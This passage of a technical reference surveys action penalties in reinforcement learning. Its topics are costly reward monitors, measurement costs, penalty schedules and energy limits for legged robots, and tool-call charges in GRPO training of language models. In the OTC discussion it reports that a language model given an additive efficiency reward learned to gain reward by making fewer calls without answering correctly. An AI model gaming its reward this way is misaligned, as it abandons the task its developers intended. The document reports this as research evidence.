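This goes to zero because log t grows much more slowly than t. The agent still tries every pair infinitely often, so Q converges to the correct values and the agent's behaviour converges to the best policy.

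The guarantee requires finite numbers of states and actions, and the agent must be able to reach every state-action pair from any state. Every task reward must be observable under some monitor state and action, and the monitor must never show a false value. Q-learning also needs a suitable learning-rate schedule.

The bound takes a long time to become useful. In a 6 × 6 grid where the agent can ask for its reward at any step, there are 36 positions, five movement actions and two monitor actions, so P is 360. If each trip takes up to 10 steps, the bound falls below 100 per cent only after about 5.6 million steps, while the experiment on this grid lasted 15,000 steps.

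### Eight small worlds and five monitors

Parisi and colleagues tested the method on eight small environments, most of which have a small coin that can distract the agent from a large one. Each had a version with visible rewards and five versions with monitors:

| Monitor | How the agent sees its reward |
|---|---|
| Random | Each nonzero reward is hidden half the time, with no charge |
| Ask | A request costs 0.2 |
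| Button | Each step with the monitor on costs 0.2, and leaving it on at the end costs 2 |
| Random experts | One of four experts is available at each step, and asking the right one costs 0.2 |
| Level up | The agent must perform a sequence of actions at 0.2 each, and a mistake resets it |

They compared their method with five others, using 100 random seeds per setting. One of the five always followed optimistic starting estimates, one was plain ε-greedy, and three combined ε-greedy with bonuses based on visit counts. All of them learned to predict hidden rewards.

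With visible rewards and no randomness, pure optimism worked best, as the researchers expected. With monitors, only the new method found the best policy in the vast majority of runs across the environments. The other methods rarely accepted the penalty for seeing rewards, so they often ended up with a worse policy. The exception was River Swim, where a current often pushes the agent back. The new method did no worse than the others there, but not significantly better.

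The researchers gave their own method low starting estimates and the others high ones. They also tried low estimates for the ε-greedy methods, which then did significantly worse, so the difference in starting estimates doesn't explain the result.

### What uniform coverage costs

The reported returns come from separate test episodes, so they leave out the penalties the agent incurred while learning. On the 6 × 6 grid with the Ask monitor, the agent saw about 7,500 rewards in 15,000 steps. At a penalty of 0.2 each, that adds up to about 1,500, in a task where the best episode earns 1.

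The agent also never stopped exploring in these experiments. With a threshold of 0.01, an agent at step 40,000 keeps exploring until it has tried every pair about 1,060 times. River Swim has only 24 pairs, but in one run of that length the agent had tried the least-visited pair just 374 times. It already behaved optimally in test episodes, but in training it was still taking penalties to observe rewards. A higher threshold would end exploration sooner, but the agent might miss rewards that are hard to observe.

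Many of these observations are also unnecessary. Krueger and colleagues point out that every chess game begins from the same position, so knowing the reward for that position can't improve any decision. Under uniform coverage, the agent takes the penalty for observing such rewards as often as for any others. It also repeatedly enters dangerous places. One of the eight grids has toxic clouds in which every action carries a penalty of 10, and the agent has to try each action there about as often as anywhere else.

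The method also needs one table of S values per pair, so its memory grows with the square of the number of pairs. The 6 × 6 grid with the Ask monitor needs about 130,000 entries. In larger environments the visit counts become useless, because there is always some pair the agent has never tried.

Broad coverage makes more sense if the agent doesn't yet know its task. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (2026) analyses a learner that explores without seeing any reward and receives the true reward afterwards. This learner can't tell in advance which states will matter, and it isn't penalized for seeing rewards. But coverage has to include actions as well as states. In a three-state example from Viteri and colleagues, an agent rewarded for spreading its time evenly over states always skips the one action that would let it learn how its world works.

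### Optimism about seeing the reward

In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) replace uniform coverage with a search for the rewards the agent hasn't seen. Their agent learns a model of the environment and the monitor, and uses two kinds of episode.

In "observe" episodes, the agent is optimistic about its chance of seeing a reward. If it has tried a pair n times without seeing the reward, it assumes that the chance on the next attempt could be as high as

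1 − e^(−b/n)

where b sets the level of confidence. With b = 3, this is 63 per cent after three failures, 10 per cent after 30 and 1 per cent after 300. Optimism works here because each attempt shows whether the reward is visible, so the agent can correct a wrong estimate.

In "optimise" episodes, the agent tries to earn as much as possible and assumes the worst about any reward it has never seen. This stops it from chasing rewards that no monitor will ever reveal, but it may also miss a large reward that it can't observe. Pessimism alone would also keep the agent away from rewards it could observe but hasn't yet, so it needs "observe" episodes as well. In practice, the number of observe episodes grows only with the logarithm of the total number of episodes.

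The new method did better than uniform coverage in 43 of 48 benchmarks and about equally well in the other five. When the researchers told the agent how the monitor works, it needed 30 per cent fewer steps on one task. They also proved a limit on the number of steps at which the agent does noticeably worse than the best cautious policy. The limit is proportional to 1/ρ, where ρ is the smallest nonzero chance of seeing a reward, so it is 20 times as large for a monitor that works 5 per cent of the time as for one that always works. A lower bound for a simpler problem suggests that this dependence on ρ is essentially unavoidable. The method still relies on visit counts, and the researchers tuned its bonuses by hand for each environment.

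*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2025) uses neural networks instead of counts. A robot waters plants in a 10 × 10 room with more than 10¹⁸ possible states. Visiting each state once, at a million per second, would take over 30,000 years. Watering a dry plant gives a reward of 1, and asking to see the reward subtracts 0.2.

A robot that learned to predict its reward soon stopped asking to see it and still watered the plants well. A robot that recorded hidden rewards as zero never stopped asking, because watering seemed to give a reward of 0.8 with a request and nothing without one. The robots explored with ε-greedy, which was probably enough because a random choice includes a request about half the time and watering is rewarded immediately. ε-greedy would be much less likely to complete the sequence that the level-up monitor requires.

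Predicting rewards also lets the robot act sensibly where it can never see them, but the predictions can be wrong. When the researchers placed cacti only in the unmonitored half of the room, the robot watered them about as often as the other plants there, although each watering reduced its reward by 1. The researchers then trained 500 reward models and had the robot plan for the worst case among ten drawn at random. In a further test, this robot watered one unfamiliar kind of plant about a fifth as often but still watered the familiar ones.

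### Paying to measure the state

Observing the state can also carry a cost. In materials research, for example, measuring how heating has changed a sample requires expensive equipment. Bellinger, Coles and colleagues (2020), in *Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization*, trained an agent that learns to estimate the state while incurring a cost for each measurement. As its estimates improved, it measured less often, and it learned about as quickly as standard Q-learning.

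Ordinary learning handles a penalty on measuring the state better than a penalty on seeing the reward. A measurement can improve the return within a few steps, whereas seeing a reward improves only later decisions. For example, an agent that stops looking at a balancing pole soon drops it and loses reward.

In *Scientific Discovery and the Cost of Measurement*, Bellinger, Drozdyuk and colleagues let standard algorithms choose at each step whether to measure. On a cart-pole task with a reward of 1 per step for 200 steps and a penalty of 0.3 per measurement, the agent learned to measure every second step. It scored about 170, compared with 140 for measuring at every step. An agent using a network with memory skipped several measurements in a row and scored higher.

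Bellinger, Crowley and Tamblyn (2023), in *Dynamic Observation Policies in Observation Cost-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, compared two methods over 20 seeds. One decides at every step whether to measure. The other chooses an action and how many times to repeat it, then always measures. These are the shares of steps with a measurement:

| Task | Decides at every step | Repeats, then measures |
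|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 73% | 44% |
| Acrobot (swinging up a two-part arm) | 49% | 69% |
| Lunar Lander | 75% | 39% |

The repeating method did better on all three tasks and on the video game Pong. The other method often stopped measuring altogether once it seemed close to success. If something then went wrong, it couldn't detect the problem, and it sometimes missed the goal or took much longer to reach it. The repeating method can't stop measuring altogether, because every sequence ends with a measurement.

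The reward in this comparison also has a flaw. The researchers gave a bonus for each step without a measurement and withheld the task reward on those steps, rather than penalizing measurements. On Lunar Lander, the method that decides at every step earned a slightly higher total although it landed successfully less often. The researchers attribute this to its longer flights, which gave it more steps to collect the bonus.

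## Walking robots: phasing penalties in, or stating them as limits

Most of the remedies described so far keep the action penalty unchanged and give the agent some other reason to act. Engineers who train walking robots usually change the penalty. Some start with a small penalty and increase it as the robot learns. Others set a limit on energy use and penalize the robot only when it exceeds that limit.

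### Why the robot stands still

ANYmal is a four-legged robot the size of a medium dog, with twelve motorised joints. Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, trained it in simulation to follow commands for speed and turning rate, then ran the learned policy on the real robot. The task reward depends on how closely the robot matches the command. Penalties apply to torque, joint speed, slipping feet and abrupt changes of torque, among other things.

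The researchers describe a dilemma in choosing the penalties on torque and joint speed. If the penalties are small, the robot moves unnaturally, in ways that may not work on real hardware. If they are large, the robot stands still, because standing is already a good local optimum.

A robot that stands still avoids most of the penalties, though it is still penalized for the motor effort of holding itself up. It also earns part of the task reward, because that reward falls gradually as the error grows. With the published weights, turning exactly as commanded earns 1.5 per second. Standing still when told to turn at 1.2 radians per second, the fastest command in the main task, earns 1.07. A perfect turn earns only 0.43 per second more than standing still, and the joint-speed penalty alone cancels this gain if all twelve joints move at about 1.1 radians per second.

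The robot also starts close to this local optimum. Its policy outputs target angles for the joints, so an untrained network keeps the robot roughly in its standing pose. Hwangbo and colleagues prefer this to a policy that outputs torques, which would make the robot fall over in many early attempts.

A robot can also avoid penalties by falling, which ends the episode. If the penalty for missing the commanded speed kept growing with the error, an untrained robot would lose so much reward per second that it would do better to fall. The researchers therefore capped this penalty.

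### A charge that grows during training

Their solution is a curriculum, a training schedule that starts easy and gets harder. They multiply every cost, except the ones that express the task itself, by a factor k. It starts at 0.3, and after each training iteration they raise it to the power 0.997:

k₀ = 0.3, kⱼ₊₁ = kⱼ^0.997

After j iterations the factor is 0.3^(0.997^j), which climbs towards 1:

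| Iteration | Factor k |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.41 |
| 200 | 0.52 |
| 500 | 0.76 |
| 811 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.94 |

The factor can't start at zero under this rule, because zero raised to the power 0.997 is still zero. At k = 0.3, the joints can move at 2.0 radians per second, instead of 1.1, before the joint-speed penalty cancels the gain from a perfect turn, so the robot can move more clumsily while it is learning and still gain from turning.

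The lawnmower example shows why the timing matters. The average return, 10x⁵ − 0.5x, starts to rise only when x, the chance of performing each operation, exceeds 0.32. Multiplying the penalty by 0.3 lowers this turning point to 0.23. Someone who starts at 0.28 therefore gives up under the full penalty but improves under the reduced one. Raising the factor raises the turning point again, and the person's x has to stay above it for them to keep improving.

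Once x has reached 0.9, the full penalty hardly matters, because the reward contributes about 33 to the slope of the return and the penalty only −0.5. A practised person who hesitates a little more barely reduces the penalty and often fails to start the mower. A robot that already walks likewise loses task reward if it stops, unlike one that has never walked, so it mainly learns from the penalty to walk with less effort.

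A schedule can also hide a penalty that is too high. When the penalty is above 2 per operation, the best policy is to leave the mower alone. But a learner who already performs every operation reliably and follows the slope would keep mowing at a loss until the penalty reached 10.

Hwangbo and colleagues say that the starting factor should be low enough to keep the robot from tending to stand still at first, and that a designer can tune it by watching the first hundred iterations. They chose the exponent so that the factor reaches about 0.9 or more by the end of training. They used the same starting factor and exponent for walking, fast running and getting up after a fall, and they suspect that many other schedules would work as well.

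The trained robot walked efficiently. In a test with random commands, it used 78.1 watts of mechanical power on average, against 97.3 for the best earlier controller, and followed the commands more accurately. The paper is good evidence that experienced engineers met the problem and solved it. But the result reflects the whole method, including a learned model of the motors. The paper doesn't compare different starting factors or report how often the robot stood still without the curriculum, so we can't tell how much of the success came from the curriculum.

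### Training with and without the schedule

In *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Aractingi, Léziart and colleagues tested a similar schedule on a smaller four-legged robot. They too found that the agent could learn to stand still, because this avoided several penalties at once. They multiply the penalties by a factor that rises linearly from 0 to 1, so the robot first learns to follow the commanded velocity in any way it can.

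They trained three policies with the schedule and three without it. The policies trained without it learned more slowly, varied more between runs and reached a lower final reward. They kept the penalties small but followed the commands poorly. In another test with no penalties, the robot learned to follow the commands fully, but its movements would have incurred very large penalties. So the penalties were needed, but applying them in full from the start made the task harder to learn.

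The researchers normally introduce rough ground only near the end of training. In another comparison, they kept the penalty schedule but used rough ground from the start, and the policies again avoided the penalties but followed the commands poorly. A schedule tied to the iteration count raises the penalties whether or not the robot has learned to walk.

The most systematic test comes from Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, who used simulated robots. They split the reward into a task part and a behaviour part, which contains penalties for effort or jerky motion:

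r = (1 − w) · r_task + w · r_behaviour

w is 0 in the first phase and rises to its target value in the second. On four robot-arm tasks with a target of w = 0.25, average success was 62.1 per cent when the full reward applied from the start and 97.6 per cent with two phases. The experiments used three random seeds per setting.

At w = 0.75, both versions had success rates near zero. Poor exploration probably doesn't explain the two-phase result, because the same first phase was enough to learn these tasks when the later penalties were lower. The agents apparently learned the tasks in the first phase and stopped doing them in the second. Raising w also shrinks the task reward, so going from 0.25 to 0.75 makes the penalties nine times as large relative to that reward, and at that ratio acting may no longer be worthwhile. A neural network therefore won't necessarily keep acting at a loss, as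 the lawnmower learner does.

Freitag and colleagues also varied when to switch. Switching after 250,000 steps gave worse results than switching after 500,000 or a million, but better results than using the full reward throughout. They prefer to switch when the task reward stops improving. But the task reward is also flat before the agent has learned anything, so they also require it to be at least 1.5 times that of a random policy. How gradually the penalties then rose made little difference.

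The switch can also make a successful first-phase policy worse, as sometimes happened in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions* (2024), an earlier version of this work. Freitag and colleagues also cite a 2025 study of autonomous trucks that found phased-in reward terms largely ineffective. Freitag and colleagues' method worked best when the agent could learn the task but the penalties interfered with the exploration it needed.

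### Schedules in current use

Penalty schedules are still common in robotics, and a later section describes similar ones for language models. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) trains a separate policy for each of many simulated robots. All penalties, including the one on torque, rise linearly from zero during training. The paper says this makes the exact penalty weights matter less, which is useful when they can't be tuned for every robot. *Shape Your Body* (2026), which also covers many robot designs, combines 19 penalty terms with a curriculum coefficient between 0 and 1.

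Atanassov, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *GeCCo*, tie a penalty to how well the robot performs. Their policy makes a newer version of ANYmal place its feet on chosen targets. A robot that completes at least ten stages of a foot plan in an episode moves up a level, and one that completes fewer than five moves down. The penalty for wrong or broken contacts starts at zero and grows by 0.25 per level, so unlike a penalty on a fixed timetable, it falls again if the robot starts to fail. The energy penalty has a constant weight, so the schedule covers only the penalties that a beginner would incur most often.

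In *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion*, Choi, Kim and Kim (2026) trained a humanoid with an extra penalty on the energy its motors put into the motion. The penalty is strongest at the start of training and fades to zero, the reverse of the schedule described above. By the argument so far, this should encourage the robot to stand still.

The difference is that the robot also receives a reward for progress during the same period. This reward is a fixed amount given whenever the robot moves in the commanded direction within a broad range of speeds, so even a clumsy step forward is rewarded. With the progress reward, the robot learned to keep stepping after about 1,700 to 2,600 training updates, compared with about 7,000 under the ordinary reward. The researchers point out that the two setups may also differ in other ways. On flat ground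 at 1 metre per second, the progress reward and the early penalty together reduced the energy used per metre by 5.9 per cent.

When Choi and colleagues removed the progress reward but kept the early penalty and a simulated downhill slope, training produced odd gaits. Some robots moved on one leg, and others walked but used much more energy. An early penalty can therefore be harmless if small improvements earn reward, as in the arm tasks where Curi and colleagues found that greedy planning was enough.

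### A moderate charge that did no harm

Aractingi and colleagues also measured how large a penalty a walking robot tolerates. They varied the weight of the penalty on power lost to friction and to heat in the motors, and tested each trained policy in simulation for five seconds at 1.5 metres per second, its top commanded speed.

| Penalty weight | Power (W) | Velocity error (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.7 | 0.079 |
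| 0.1 | 16.2 | 0.083 |
| 1 | 13.7 | 0.092 |
| 2 | 12.0 | 0.121 |
| 4 | 10.2 | 0.145 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 0.198 |
| 20 | 5.5 | 0.275 |

A penalty weight of 1 cut power by 23 per cent, while the error rose by only 0.013 metres per second, far less than its variation within each test. Higher weights saved more power but reduced accuracy. Part of the saving probably came from posture. The robot's body rose by about 2 centimetres between weights of 0 and 10, and straighter legs need less power to carry the same load.

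The robot did not suddenly stop walking at any weight in the table. Aractingi and colleagues write that training fails above a weight of 10, yet the policy at 20 still averaged more than 1.2 metres per second. It may have failed in other respects, such as gait quality.

The researchers presumably trained these policies with the penalty schedule, which they describe as part of their standard method. The table therefore shows how a penalty affects a robot that has had a chance to learn to walk first. A weight of 1 could still be harmful if applied from the first iteration.

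The choice of what to penalize also matters. A policy trained with separate penalties on torque, joint speed and joint acceleration used 15.5 watts and had an error of 0.122. The policy trained with the single power penalty at weight 1 used less power and had a lower error, and the designer had only one number to tune.

### Charging only above a limit

A schedule still requires the designer to choose a final penalty weight. The alternative is to choose how much the robot may spend. In a constrained Markov decision process, the agent has to

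maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ b

where J_R is the expected task reward of policy π, J_C is its expected total action cost, and b is the limit. The limit applies to the average, so a single episode may exceed it.

The usual way to solve this problem is to introduce a Lagrange multiplier λ, which acts as an adjustable penalty weight. The algorithm alternates between two steps. First it changes the policy in the direction

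∇J_R(π) − λ · ∇J_C(π)

and then it updates the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + β · (J_C(π) − b))

The learning rate β sets how quickly λ changes. λ rises when the policy exceeds the limit b and falls, but never below zero, when the policy stays under it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned penalty for exceeding the limit.

If λ starts at zero and the action cost stays below the limit, the second term in the policy update vanishes. The agent then learns from the task reward alone, so the cost of trying an action does not lower its return. That includes the cost added by random noise, which pushed the Mountain Car agent towards smaller forces.

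Suppose a beginner presses 12 of the mower's controls at random in each attempt. That gives eight chances to hit the right sequence of five, so an attempt succeeds less than 1 per cent of the time and earns about 0.08 on average. A fixed penalty of 0.1 per press subtracts 1.2, which gives the beginner a reason to give up. With a limit of 15 presses per attempt instead, the 12 presses incur no penalty and that reason disappears. In a batch without a success, all attempts then earn the same reward, so the results no longer mislead the beginner into pressing less. Finding the right sequence still takes just as long.

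### How the multiplier can overshoot

The original problem can return if the limit is below the number of presses a beginner makes. Suppose the limit is 6 presses, enough for the correct sequence of five, and β is 0.01. The beginner's first 12 presses exceed the limit by 6, so λ rises to 0.06. The penalty for pressing 12 controls is now 0.72, far more than the 0.08 it earns, so the beginner starts to press fewer.

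Suppose the number of presses falls steadily from 12 to 6 over ten updates. By the time spending meets the limit, λ has grown to 0.33, because it has been adding up the excess from every update. Meeting the limit doesn't bring λ back down. Six presses still cost about 2 per attempt, so the beginner keeps cutting back and may stop altogether. λ falls quickly only after the beginner stops, by 0.06 per update, and reaches zero within about six updates. By then every return is zero, and nothing in the data favours pressing again. The correct sequence would have earned at least 8 after the charge throughout.

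In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) explain this behaviour in terms of control engineering. The standard update is an integral controller, which reacts to accumulated error, so it tends to overshoot and oscillate. They add two terms, one that responds to the current excess over the limit and one that responds to how fast the cost is changing. The penalty can then start to fall while the cost is still falling towards the limit.

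*Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) points out that the accumulated term grows especially fast when the limit is tight and the initial policy is poor. It therefore replaces the running sum with a weighted average in which old errors gradually count for less. If a policy exceeds its limit by 6 for ten updates in a row, the sum reaches 60, but an average that starts at zero never exceeds 6.

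The multiplier's settings also need care. According to *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a widely used set of test tasks, a low starting value delays the agent's search for safe policies. This delay is a drawback when the penalty is on dangerous actions, but it is useful for a penalty on energy use because it gives the robot time to find out what moving can achieve.

### Limits and fixed penalties compared

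In *ECO*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared an energy limit with a fixed energy penalty on BRUCE, a humanoid robot 70 centimetres tall. Their method limits motor energy to 60 joules over 24 seconds of walking at 0.1 metres per second, an average of 2.5 watts. A second limit keeps the gait symmetrical. The multiplier on each limit starts at zero. For comparison, they trained policies using PPO with the fixed penalty, trying nine weights from 0.001 to 0.1.

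None of the nine weights gave a satisfactory result in simulation. Low weights hardly reduced energy use, and high weights made the robot unstable, so it often fell. Unlike ANYmal, it did not learn to stand still. This may be partly because a fall ends the episode, and the energy penalty with it. With the limit, the robot's energy use settled near 60 joules and it kept walking for almost the full episode, averaged over ten random seeds.

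The researchers then ran the policies on the real robot at nearly equal speeds:

| Controller | Speed (m/s) | Motor power (W) |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional planner | 0.124 | 9.1 |
| PPO with a fixed energy penalty | 0.126 | 3.9 |
| Energy limit with a multiplier | 0.122 | 1.7 |

The limit may not account for all of this large difference. The constrained method discounts future energy use by a factor of 0.90 per step and future reward by 0.994. At 100 steps per second, its energy term covers only about the next tenth of a second, whereas a penalty inside the reward covers more than a second and a half. The methods therefore differ in how they attribute energy use to actions, as well as in how they set the penalty weight.

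Once λ has settled, the policy update is the same as with a fixed penalty of that size, so the limit's advantage must come from finding a suitable weight automatically or from the low penalty early in training. Using the final value of λ as a fixed penalty from the first iteration would separate the two explanations. If the robot then failed to walk, the advantage would come from the gradual rise in the penalty, as it does in the ANYmal curriculum.

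The penalty was probably small early in training, even though the robot exceeded its energy limit. PPO without a suitable penalty used about 100 joules, so early policies were well above the limit of 60. But Huang and colleagues update λ with Adam, an optimiser whose step size depends little on the size of the error. With a learning rate of 0.001, λ can rise by only about 0.1 in the first hundred iterations, however much energy the robot uses. In their tests, energy use settled at about 60 joules with learning rates of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 after some initial fluctuation, so overshooting did no lasting harm on this task.

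The designer still has to tune the limit. Huang and colleagues tried 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 joules and found that 60 best balanced energy use and stability. A limit in joules is easier to interpret than a penalty weight, and they started their search from the energy an ordinary PPO policy used. Adding more limits made training harder, and episodes were much shorter with five limits, including one on collisions between the robot's own limbs, than with two.

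Freitag and colleagues object that many costs have no natural limit. A battery has a fixed capacity, but nobody can say how much jerkiness is acceptable, and less is always better. Below the limit, the agent can explore without penalty, but for the same reason it has no incentive to reduce the cost further. They prefer a penalty that keeps pushing the cost down after the agent has learned the task.

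Constraining speed instead of the action cost avoids this objection. *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019) trains a simulated four-legged robot to use as little electrical power as possible while keeping its forward speed above a minimum. The robot exceeded the minimum speed by less and used less power than one trained with a fixed penalty. Standing still breaks the constraint, so the multiplier on speed rises until moving is worth the power it uses. This works for walking because even a small movement changes the speed. If the task gave a reward only at the end of a long sequence of actions, a larger multiplier would not help, because it would multiply a reward the robot has never received.

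## Language models charged for tool calls

A language model that can search the web or run code often does so unnecessarily, so developers subtract a small penalty from its reward for each tool call. With the most common training method, on questions the model can't yet answer, a penalty of a thousandth of a point per call discourages calls exactly as much as a penalty of a tenth, so making the penalty very small does not make it safe.

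### Scoring answers against each other

A language model calls a tool by writing the call as text, for example a search query or a short program. Software outside the model runs the call and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. It may make several calls before its final answer. The reward is usually 1 if that answer is correct and 0 otherwise.

Most of the studies in this section use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each question, the model writes a group of answers, often eight or 16. The algorithm then turns the reward Rᵢ of each answer into a score:

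Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

This score replaces the advantage in the policy-gradient formula, so GRPO doesn't need a critic to predict returns. The score applies to everything the model wrote in an answer, including its tool calls. If all the rewards in a group are equal, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

### Why developers charge for calls

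In *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) write the general goal as task reward minus λ times cost, the same form as the energy penalties for robots. The cost can be the number of calls, fees, delay or risk. In *Scores Are Not Decisions*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add that unneeded tools take up space in the model's context and expose private data to more services.

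Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More!*, studied a 7-billion-parameter model trained to search using earlier researchers' methods, which rewarded only correct answers. It made 3.3 searches per question on a standard set of factual questions. With a charge for searching, it made 1.04, and its accuracy hardly changed, going from 44.9 to 44.6 per cent. About two searches in three had therefore been unnecessary. A smaller model of the same family made only 1.7 searches per question without a charge, so the problem may grow with model size.

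*AdaTIR* (Fang and Sun, 2026) gives the example of a model asked how much shorter a candle gets in four hours if it loses 2 centimetres every hour. The model worked out the answer, 8, and then wrote a program to multiply 2 by 4.

Tool calls can also distract a model from the question, because it may start debugging a program that returns an unexpected result. Fang and Sun attribute 58 per cent of the unpenalized model's errors on hard competition problems to such distractions. This figure excludes problems that both of their models failed.

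*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) tested a penalty of 0.05 per tool call, applied only to correct answers. A 7-billion-parameter model went from 6.83 calls per question to 2.77, with no loss of accuracy. The penalty was mild. A correct answer earned 1 before the penalty, and a wrong one earned −1. Because the penalty counted at most 16 calls, a correct answer always earned at least 0.2.

Some rewards encourage needless calls. In *Synthesize and Reward* (2026), the model earns credit for completing the required steps of a task, and every extra call is another chance to match one of them. A penalty counteracts this by discouraging calls beyond a budget that depends on the task's complexity. Removing the penalty lowered the overall result by about 9 points, so a well-designed penalty can improve performance as well as save money.

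Making fewer tool calls mainly benefits whoever pays for them. *RideWay* (2026) asked people which of two conversations with an assistant they preferred. In the 22 pairs that differed only in the number of tool calls, the votes split evenly, but people did mind extra turns of conversation.

### Eight wrong answers

Suppose a model writes eight answers to a hard question, all of them wrong. Two answers use no calls, two use one, two use two and two use three. Each call carries a charge of c, so the rewards are 0, −c, −2c and −3c, twice each. (The calculations in this subsection are this reference's own.)

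The mean reward is −1.5c and the standard deviation is about 1.118c. The score of an answer without calls is therefore

(0 + 1.5c) / 1.118c = +1.34

and an answer with three calls gets −1.34. The charge c cancels, so these scores are the same whether a call costs 0.1 or 0.001. (Implementations usually add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, so a charge would have to be close to that constant before it lost its effect.) Without a charge, all eight rewards would be zero and the group would have no effect on the model. With a charge of any size, the flat signal becomes a deceptive one at full strength.

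Groups with a correct answer push the other way, but dividing by the standard deviation weakens their effect relative to groups without one. With a charge of 0.01 per call, the standard deviation is 0.011 in a group without a success and about 0.33 in a group with one, so the algorithm magnifies reward differences in the failed group about 29 times as much.

To see which effect wins, suppose that only answers with three calls can be correct, and that each of them is correct with probability q. Multiplying every answer's score by its number of calls and adding up the results gives a rough measure of whether training encourages calling. It treats all calls alike and ignores the length of the answers. The table lists the value of q above which the average over many groups favours calling:

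| Charge per call | Subtracting the mean only | Also dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 33% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 3% | 40% |
| 0.001 | 0.3% | 40% |

If the algorithm only subtracts the mean reward, a smaller penalty on tool calls solves most of the problem. If it also divides by the standard deviation, the success rate above which training encourages calling never falls much below 40 per cent, however small the penalty. For example, suppose a model's answers succeed 10 per cent of the time when it makes three calls, each with a penalty of 0.01. Its average reward is 0.07 with the calls and zero without them, but training still discourages calling.

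The scoring method overstates the penalty for tool calls precisely on the questions where the model has not yet succeeded. In the lawnmower and Deep Sea examples, by contrast, the exact gradient of the return at least pointed in the right direction once successes were common enough for their rewards to outweigh the penalties for trying.

### Charging only correct answers

If the charge applies only to correct answers, a group of eight wrong answers has no effect because they all earn zero. If only one answer is correct and it used three calls, it gets a score of +2.65 and the others get −0.38, again whatever the size of the charge, as long as the charge leaves some reward. A single success with calls therefore favours calling, and groups with no correct answers don't discourage it.

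Wang and colleagues used this idea in their method, OTC (optimal tool call-controlled policy optimisation). They multiply the reward for correctness by a factor for efficiency, so a wrong answer earns zero however many calls it makes. In the simpler version of the method, the factor for m calls is

cos( mπ / (2m + c) )

where c is a constant that they set to the largest number of calls allowed. For search that is four, so the factor is 1 with no calls, 0.87 with one, 0.71 with two and 0.5 with four. A correct answer that uses every available search still earns half the reward.

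The version for GRPO compares the number of calls used for each answer, m, with the fewest calls, n, that have produced a correct answer to the same question. If n is at least one, a correct answer earns sin(mπ/(m + n)). When one search is enough, a correct answer earns the full reward with one search and 0.71 with three. When a question needs three searches, a correct answer that uses three earns the full reward.

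Wang and colleagues also tried adding the efficiency term to the reward instead of multiplying the reward by it. The model then increased its reward by making fewer calls, without getting the answer right. They mention this only in a footnote and give no figures, but it is direct evidence that rewarding efficiency even when the answer is wrong teaches a model to give up on the task.

These are some of their results with the multiplied reward, for models trained with PPO or GRPO:

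| Model and task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Calls before | Calls after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, factual questions, PPO | 44.9% | 44.6% | 3.28 | 1.04 |
| 3B, factual questions, PPO | 40.3% | 35.5% | 1.74 | 1.01 |
| 3B, factual questions, GRPO | 40.4% | 44.4% | 1.43 | 1.01 |
| 7B, 2024 competition maths, GRPO | 36.7% | 36.7% | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| 1.5B, 2024 competition maths, GRPO | 23.3% | 20.0% | 2.2 | 1.1 |

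The competition has only 30 problems, so the drop from 23.3 to 20.0 per cent is a difference of one problem. The loss of almost five points for the 3B model with PPO is harder to attribute to chance. That model made fewer needless searches to begin with, so the penalty had fewer to remove.

A conditional charge can still hide a useful tool if the model has another way to earn reward. Suppose an untrained model is correct 30 per cent of the time after one search and 28 per cent of the time by guessing. Searching earns an average reward of 0.87 × 0.30 = 0.26 and guessing earns 0.28, so the model learns to guess. It may never get the practice that would have made its searches correct 60 per cent of the time. The risk in the grid worlds also depended on how much reward the uncharged behaviour earned compared with early attempts at the useful action.

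*CARE-PO* (2026) raises two further objections to OTC. The reference number n comes from the model's own answers, so it drifts as the model changes. Each training run also fixes one balance between accuracy and tool calls, so a developer who wants a different balance has to train again.

### A charge that grows with success

In *Learning When Not to Act*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) warn that strong penalties early in training may discourage a model from exploring tools, so that it learns to avoid them instead of learning when they help. This is the closest parallel in language models to ANYmal's dilemma, but they don't test it. They raise the concern about OTC, which doesn't penalize tool calls when the answer is wrong, so it applies better to methods that penalize tool calls whether or not the answer is right.

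Their own method, EAPO, makes the charge depend on how well the model already does on each question. Let d be the share of the 16 answers that are wrong. An answer with k more calls than the most economical correct one has its reward multiplied by

d + (1 − d) · e^(−βk)

where β sets the strength of the penalty and is normally 1. With two extra calls and only two correct answers out of 16, the factor is 0.89, so the calls cost a ninth of the reward. With 14 correct answers it is 0.24, and the same two calls cost three quarters. The charge thus arrives late, like the penalties in the robot curriculum, but separately for each question and only after the model has learned to answer it.

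The method also forbids tools in at least two of the 16 answers. Ordinary training produces very few answers without tool calls, so it gives little evidence about which questions the model could answer alone. The tool-free answers supply that evidence, but they don't help the model find its first success with a tool.

Chen and colleagues trained models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics and on questions that require several searches. These are the averages for the 7B model:

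| | GRPO | EAPO |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, correct answers | 60.2% | 63.5% |
| Mathematics, calls | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Search questions, F1 score | 46.8 | 51.6 |
| Search questions, calls | 2.87 | 2.08 |

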